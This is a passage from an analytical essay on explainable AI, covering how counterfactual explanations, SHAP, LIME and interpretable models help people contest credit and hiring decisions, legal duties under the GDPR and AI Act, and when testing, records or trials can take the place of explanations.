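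| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the recorded data | The model or the data may be wrong |

Suppose τ is 0.5 and 60% of people with the applicant's features repay, but the model estimates 40%. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, so she has good grounds to challenge it. If she would have lost her job and defaulted, the refusal was still normatively correct, but nobody could have known that at the time.

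### An error somewhere nearby

People can look for mistakes by comparing an explanation with a rule of thumb, for instance that two almost identical applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual very close to the applicant appears to break this rule. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the rule applies to both cases, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the proof doesn't establish which one.

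In their example, each applicant has a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The lender should therefore approve people from 0.5 upwards. Its model instead estimates

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise,

so it approves people above 0.25 and up to 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal, and learns that 0.26 would have been enough. She has found a real error, but the error is that the lender would approve someone at 0.26, who would probably default. Her own refusal is correct, because her chance of repaying is only 0.2.

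An applicant at 0.8 would also get an estimate of 0.4 and be refused, this time wrongly. The nearest approval is again only 0.06 away, at 0.74, although this applicant has an excellent case and the first has none. It is strange that a lower value would have helped the second applicant, which suggests that the refusal was wrong. But it doesn't prove it, because the lender could reply that the approval at 0.74 was the mistake.

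Something similar happened with real data on 1,000 German credit applicants. A model refused a person who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for 38 more is unlikely to make anyone more creditworthy, but the lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing both loans. The model was also poor. The researchers had deliberately let it overfit, and it was right for 68% of test applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for about 70%.

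Freiesleben and colleagues obtain similar results for two other methods. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability increases. The model's estimates near 0.6 are therefore wrong, but it still makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of this applicant. Anchors, a later method from LIME's designers, searches for conditions that are almost always enough to determine the model's decision. For an applicant at 0.55, the condition "between 0.25 and 0.75" guarantees approval. This reveals that the model would wrongly approve an applicant at 0.49, but its approval at 0.55 is correct.

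These results assume that the rules of thumb are sound, which favours the explanations. In practice, similar people should sometimes get different decisions, as when one applicant is 17 and the other has just turned 18. However, the proofs only rule out certainty. A strange explanation may still make it more likely that the applicant's own refusal was wrong, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

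### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models. A lender that repeats its training with different random settings will get models with similar accuracy that disagree about some people. Suppose it trains 100, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

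probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The bound can never exceed 50%, and it describes how often the training procedure goes wrong, not whether this refusal is an error. Most of the models here agree with the lender. The disagreement does show that the result depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to review it. Even full agreement would not prove the lender right, since 100 models trained on the same faulty data can all make the same mistake.

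Wrong input data gives an applicant a stronger case. For example, the lender may have put a court judgment against someone else with the same name on the applicant's record. If the model approves the applicant once the record is corrected, a lender that trusts the model can't consistently defend the refusal. The researchers want applicants to be able to see the data the lender used and test corrected values in the model.

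Finally, a person can challenge a decision by presenting a relevant fact that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, for example, the student can show earlier drafts or the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that with ideal models, taking more facts into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models are not ideal, and a lender rarely has one that includes the new fact, so a loan applicant has to persuade a person. Some wrong refusals will still be impossible to challenge, because the applicant would need evidence of a future event, such as a lottery win.

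The researchers argue that the GDPR may give people a right to all this evidence. That reading is quite natural for overlooked facts, since the GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision. But it is a stretch to derive a duty to train many rival models from a right to learn how the lender's actual procedure works.

They accept that their proposals would burden lenders, but question whether a lender that cannot support challenges should automate its decisions at all. American regulators once took a similar position in circulars on models too complex to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, although lenders still have to give specific reasons for a refusal.

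### Is a reason to look again enough?

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence strong enough to overturn it. They adopt the lower standard, so an applicant only has to show a serious possibility of error. This is the best available defense of counterfactuals, because an error close to the applicant's case may well meet that standard. The two papers also differ less than they seem to, since an applicant who tries out corrected values in a model produces her own counterfactuals.

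Counterfactuals are strongest in challenges based on discrimination, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white. This counterfactual is about the decision he received, so he does not have to infer anything from an error in a similar case. The decision may also be unlawful even if the model predicts job performance accurately.

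An employer is unlikely to volunteer that counterfactual. The usual methods for choosing counterfactuals look for things the person could change, so they avoid race, sex and age. As Bordt and colleagues warned, an employer can also choose whichever true explanation suits it. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. A full check therefore has to test every combination of changes. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations, and ten give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023.

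Challenging a decision can require evidence that an explanation doesn't provide, as in Kyle Behm's case. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software used his answers to a personality test. The resulting lawsuit argued that the test was irrelevant to the work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. A counterfactual explanation could show that Behm would have got an interview with a better test score, but not that his illness had caused the low score or that the illness did not affect his work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the last point, which another applicant with the same score might not have.

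Specialist knowledge can matter just as much. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan who, according to a model, has a high risk of chronic fatigue because of his diet, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave the body with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would help him only if he knew all this.

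They disagree with Wachter and colleagues about how useful counterfactuals are for finding wrong data. If a bank has recorded a customer's debts incorrectly, a counterfactual about her debts would reveal the error, but she might receive one about her job instead. They think it is easier and more reliable to ask her to check the record. That seems right for a loan form with 20 entries, but with thousands she would still need some indication of which ones mattered.

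Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. The company would then no longer choose which explanation applicants get. Each answer reveals something about the model, so the limit protects trade secrets and other people's data, but it also makes an applicant more likely to miss the evidence she needs. A few dozen questions would probably be a reasonable compromise. One earlier attack needed about 1,000 to copy an income classifier reasonably well, although applicants could get around the limit by pooling their answers. Nobody has yet shown that the results would justify the cost of the case workers, and Huang and Grote leave that question open.

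### Justification in place of explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. He distinguishes how someone reached a decision from what justifies it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them to the judgment, not to describe which neurons fired in the judge's brain during the trial. A Polish court that relies on an expert cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

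Górski is right that an attribution is not a justification. Showing that income lowered a score by 20 points does not show that income was a fair reason to refuse the loan. He also cites his earlier research, in which lawyers who saw documents with the most influential passages highlighted were unsure how to interpret the highlights.

But a justification that need not match the model's workings could be worse than a confusing explanation. If a model refused someone a loan because of her neighbourhood, the bank could still write a plausible justification based on her debts. The comparison with judges obscures this problem. A judge's stated reasons matter whatever the judge was thinking, because a higher court can overturn a judgment if those reasons do not support it. A bank's reasons would work the same way only if the bank had to reconsider its decision whenever they turned out to be false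 or insufficient. Górski suggests that language models could write such justifications with the help of expert rules, but acknowledges that these models sometimes state falsehoods. That makes it more important to check the text against what the credit model did.

### Matching methods to legal duties

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It concludes that each area needs explanations with different properties and that no current method fully provides them. The methods fall short mainly in faithfulness and in estimating how far to trust an explanation.

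Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, went further and ranked ten methods. They scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then weighted the properties according to how strongly they thought each article of the AI Act required them. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, faithfulness, robustness and simplicity each make up a third of the total. Their scores give these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

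| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (simple rules based on SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several different counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The scores are less precise than they look. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reading the literature. SHAP got 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues had built discriminatory models whose bias it usually failed to reveal. Lowering that score to 1 would still leave SHAP in first place. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score is not proof of compliance.

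A bigger problem is that none of the seven properties measures whether a person could use the explanation to challenge a decision, which legal scholars seem to care about. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation and asked whether these would satisfy the GDPR. The experts' views were mixed, and the study could not conclude that any of the methods complied. Their judgments depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

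### People who have contested decisions

Those experts were judging explanations on other people's behalf. There is little evidence about how people who contest decisions use the explanations they receive, and the best-known court cases don't provide it. The disputes over Dun & Bradstreet's and SCHUFA's credit scores were about getting an explanation, so they show how hard that can be but not how people use one. The drivers who took Uber to court in Amsterdam benefited from a finding that people had played almost no part in deactivating their accounts, and that finding did not depend on understanding the software. Disputes settled by negotiation rarely leave a public record.

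An experiment could fill part of this gap. Researchers could plant errors in some applicants' records, refuse a mix of good and bad applications, and give people either a counterfactual, a copy of their record or a few queries to the model. They could then count how many wrong refusals people got reversed. They would also have to count the correct refusals that reviewers reversed, because a persuasive explanation might help applicants with a weak case as much as those with a strong one.

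## How do the needs differ, and when would testing, records or a simpler model do instead?

People who contest a decision need an explanation of their own case and can rarely check it. An engineer debugging the same model can look at thousands of cases and test every suspicion. These are the typical circumstances of the five needs:

| | Debugging | Clinical use | Crash investigation | Security | Legal rights |
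|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Developers and testers | The doctor | Investigators and courts | Security teams | The person affected |
| About what | The whole model, often starting from one odd output | One patient | One crash, then every car with the same software | The whole model, and each suspicious input | One decision |
| When | Mostly before release | Before acting on the prediction | After the event | Before release and during use | After the decision |
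| Time available | Days or weeks | Minutes, sometimes less | Months or years | Weeks for tests, a fraction of a second to screen a request | Weeks |
| How faithful | Enough to suggest a useful test | Enough to look different when the prediction is wrong | Enough to support a finding about the cause | Enough to hold up against someone trying to evade it | Enough to show what decided this case |
| Access | Weights, training data and unlimited queries | The output and the patient's records | Logs, and the software if the company cooperates | Everything, though an attacker may have a copy too | Usually a letter, sometimes the data |
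| Do interests agree? | Yes | Mostly | No, because the maker may have to pay | No, because the attacker adapts | Often not |

An engineer can work with a heatmap that is often wrong, because they can check a suspicion just by editing the picture and rerunning the model. A refused applicant gets one explanation and can't rerun anything, so an error in the explanation may never be found. The people who most need a faithful explanation therefore often have little way to test it.

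*Explanation for Whom?* argues that a developer and a regulator can study the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual measures of quality, such as faithfulness and stability, describe how an explanation relates to the model, but they don't show whether it answers the question someone asked.

### Where the needs conflict

Engineers benefit from detail that other people can't use. After the missed brain bleed, an engineer might compare the network's activations on thousands of scans, while the patient wants to know why nobody caught the mistake. Preece and colleagues warn that a detailed account of a model's internals may overwhelm the recipient, and suggest building explanations in layers. For a program that recognises gorillas in wildlife photographs, developers would get a saliency map, users would also get a description of the gorilla's features,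 and people worried about ethics would get examples showing that the program doesn't label humans as gorillas.

Layered explanations work well when the parties disagree only about the amount of detail. They help less when the party holding the explanation doesn't want to share it, as might be the case with a lender that has refused a loan.

Disclosing a system's rules can also help criminals evade them. Suppose a bank's software flags transfers above £9,000 as possible fraud. An honest customer whose payment was blocked would benefit from knowing this, but a thief who knew it could send £8,900 instead. Rudin argues that people can game a system only if its designers measured the wrong thing, since improving a credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. That holds for a borrower who pays off a debt, but a thief who splits up a stolen sum is still committing fraud. Fraud detection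 has to rely partly on signs that criminals could avoid if they knew about them. A court or regulator can protect the customer without revealing the rule to thieves by examining it in private, as EU law allows for trade secrets.

In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) distinguish "inside" explanations, which help developers, from "outside" ones, which tell the public why something happened and what would have changed the outcome. They point out that an outside explanation can still fail to establish who is responsible.

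### What organisations use explanations for

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them were struggling to find out why their models performed badly on certain inputs. The others described how their organisations used explanations, mainly Shapley values and other attributions.

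Most of these organisations showed explanations only to their own engineers and scientists. Of the eight uses the study describes in detail, five were for engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None were for the people affected by the decisions.

The reasons were practical. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long and kept returning the same few unusual drivers, whoever was asking. Three organisations worried about privacy. Engineers had some success. At a company that analysed drivers' faces, they discovered that the detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. But they couldn't find a useful way to combine heatmaps from 100 million video frames.

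The interviews also showed that organisations generally treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation, which is questionable. One company that explains credit models had risk analysts check that a model used the same features a person would, and it complained that LIME's explanations didn't fit human intuition. Comparing a model with expert opinion is a sensible way to notice a strange model, but it is a risky way to choose an explanation method because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation of it should look wrong to an expert.

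Most of the organisations using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body that promotes good practice, so they may not be typical. There is little newer evidence. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study at news organisations, finds little earlier research on what their engineers need. It cites 22 interviews at the BBC, where official principles called for explainability but teams interpreted it differently. It also cites research showing that data scientists often trust explanation tools too much and misuse them. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. Systems that people could interact with and adapt improved their understanding the most, but were the rarest.

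Courts have since pushed companies to explain more to outsiders, as in the SCHUFA judgments. But the newer uses inside AI companies, such as auditing language models and screening requests with probes, still mainly serve developers. That fits the table, since developers debugging their own model can test an explanation freely and have no reason to mislead themselves. Their use of explanations doesn't prove that the explanations work, because engineers may keep using a tool that misleads them.

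### Using a model that people can read

Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, organisations should use an inherently interpretable model instead of training one that nobody understands and explaining it afterwards.

One of her examples is a scoring system that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for two or more past arrests and a point for being 18 to 24, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and has two more items about arrests. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. Suppose a 22-year-old has two past arrests on record and scores 2. If one of those arrests was someone else's, anyone can work out that the correct score is 1, so the 22-year-old can challenge the result without a separate explanation.

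Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS, the proprietary tool used in American courts, needs more than 130 entries. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Programs can search for such models automatically. The one that found the three-rule list mentioned earlier looks for the list that minimises

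share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong 33% of the time scores 0.36, and a list of ten rules that is wrong 30% of the time scores 0.40, so the program picks the shorter list. Setting λ therefore means deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Rudin's claim is that for many problems the answer can be almost none.

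Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful facts, such as income or age. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants were asked to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which performed as well as a black box and won a prize. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the results, they were able to correct the data and some false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it isn't a neural network.

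Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect good simple models. When data are limited, many different models are usually about equally accurate, and the larger and more varied that set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is plausible, but equally accurate models can still treat the same person differently. Two models that are each right about 900 of 1,000 people can disagree about as many as 200 of them, so replacing a network with a readable model may change who gets a loan.

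The argument is harder to apply to images. Rudin's example is a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities to name the species. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on, and the comparisons are part of its calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. But the similarity scores come from the network's earlier layers, so a reader can see which two heads the network matched but not whether it matched them by their beaks or by the lighting.

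For general-purpose language models and end-to-end driving, nobody has shown that a readable model can do as well. The language models described earlier, whose weights are mostly zero, were easier to interpret but less capable.

A readable model doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes either. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at spotting when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, contrary to Rudin, that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system and make more accurate decisions with it. Such explanations can help, but the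 experiments with faulty models give little reason to expect that they will when the model is wrong.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The milder rule looks like the better place to start, because it would make organisations try a simple model and produce the evidence to judge whether a ban is reasonable. Rudin admits that good interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that a ban applied too broadly could keep companies from working on useful systems.

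### Relying on trials

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex London argues that medicine is full of such cases, and that insisting on explanations can do harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. They got more cancer than the control group, and researchers stopped the trial early.

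London concludes that regulators should approve a medical AI for specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, test it against existing care, and keep monitoring it. He thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would endanger patients, because some would go undiagnosed.

He applies this to the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. In his view, the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. This describes the problem fairly but doesn't show that trials are the best way to find it. Doctors found the danger by reading the rule, without risking anyone, whereas a trial of sending low-risk patients home would probably have exposed it only after some people with asthma had gone without intensive care.

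Trials can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a trial with 500 patients has about a 61% chance of including no such patient. Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects, which is why London's call for monitoring after approval matters.

Another objection is that a more accurate model can lead to worse care. In an invented example, an opaque model is right for 85% of patients, and doctors follow 80% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. A readable model is right for 82%, but doctors follow 85% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. If doctors who reject wrong advice find the right diagnosis 60% of the time, the earlier formula gives an accuracy of 71.6% with the opaque model and 76.2% with the readable one. However, the flat-price experiments are a reason not to assume that readable models have this effect.

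London's approach can accommodate this if trials measure what happens to patients and not just the model's accuracy. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medicine as a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to make models work on new patients and to help doctors and machines decide well together. Researchers can measure progress on both directly, by testing the model in other hospitals and testing doctors with and without it.

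### Pursuing the goal directly

Maya Krishnan argues more broadly in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justified decision or one that doesn't discriminate. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem itself, they may overlook other ways to get what they want. Krishnan also doubts that interpretability is defined precisely enough to be a useful goal.

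A regulator can look for discrimination without any explanation of the model. It can compare approval rates between groups, as an auditor could with the models that fooled LIME and SHAP, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Records can also replace an explanation. In the Waymo school bus case, the message log showed that a remote worker had given the car a wrong answer, which nobody could have learned from the network.

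Krishnan's advice works best when people can say exactly what they want. The lender's regulator knows which groups to compare, but the researchers who found the source tag in the horse pictures didn't know to test for one. An explanation can suggest a test that nobody had thought of, even if most of the evidence then comes from the test.

Sometimes people want to know the reason for a decision. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet's software had assessed her. Proof that the software is accurate for most people would not have explained her own assessment.

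### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, then give a respectable reason for the decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use such cases to argue that people's decisions are less transparent than they seem. We accept a judge's short statement of the main considerations without asking for a record of brain activity, and they think the same kind of reasons should normally be enough from a machine.

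Zerilli and colleagues object to demands to see a system's inner workings, especially when those demands would keep a better system out of use, but they don't oppose a right to explanation. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords opposed deploying any AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying some neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decision-makers could not meet that standard. They also think it is often easier to correct a machine's bias, for instance by adding missing groups to its training data, than to change a prejudiced person's mind.

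Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is easier to reject, because we might have good reasons to expect more transparency from a machine than from a person.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give one such reason. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. It is true, in everyday terms, that the software "believed" the nose was too high, but engineers also had to know that it relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. Günther and Kasirzadeh think that because people design such systems and can change them, we have more responsibility for the systems' decisions than for other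 people's, and should by default demand more transparency.

This is convincing for engineers and investigators, who can act on the technical details, but less so for a refused borrower, who could do little with them. Zerilli and colleagues base their view of everyday reasons on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of beliefs and intentions, but Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that, for Dennett, it makes sense to attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The driving models whose stated reasons often didn't match their planned actions would fail that test, even though their explanations sound like a person's.

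### What would be enough for each need?

Testing is enough for debugging when engineers already suspect a particular fault, and a readable model is often enough when the data are a short table of facts. Neither is enough when a large network has faults that nobody has thought to test for. Explanations are worth trying in those cases because engineers can check them, although simpler methods have often worked as well for language models.

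In medicine, trials are the best basis for deciding whether a hospital should use a system, but they don't help a doctor much when a generally reliable system seems wrong about a particular patient. For risk scores based on a few measurements, a readable model can provide much of that help, because the doctor can see that it ignores, for example, the patient's rare blood disorder. For scans, there may be no equally good readable model, and a second reading or a further test is probably a safer check than a heatmap.

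Crash investigators can learn a lot if they have complete records and can replay the event. Showing that a model of car is safer than human drivers on average would be a good reason to allow it on the road, but it wouldn't explain why one of those cars hit a pedestrian. A human-style explanation wouldn't be enough either, for the same reason as in the Boeing crash. If the car uses an end-to-end network, investigators may have to change the network's internal activations as well as the replayed scene, and they can do neither unless the company has kept the exact software.

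Being readable doesn't protect a model from attack. Anyone could read the stop sign model's 1,000 weights, which made it easy to calculate how to fool it. Security teams mainly need tests by attackers who know how the defence works and keep adapting to it. Access to the network's activations also helps these teams build monitors that need little compute, even if they don't understand what the activations mean.

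Accuracy is the poorest substitute for an explanation when legal rights are at stake. Knowing that a credit model is right about 95% of applicants doesn't help someone in the other 5% show that the bank was wrong. A copy of the data the bank used may be enough to expose a false entry, and tests by a regulator can reveal discrimination across many applicants. For the applicant's own case, Rudin's alternative of a readable model is the most promising, because the FICO competition suggests that lenders could use one without losing accuracy. A lender would still have to disclose the formula, and someone at the bank would need the authority to reverse the decision.
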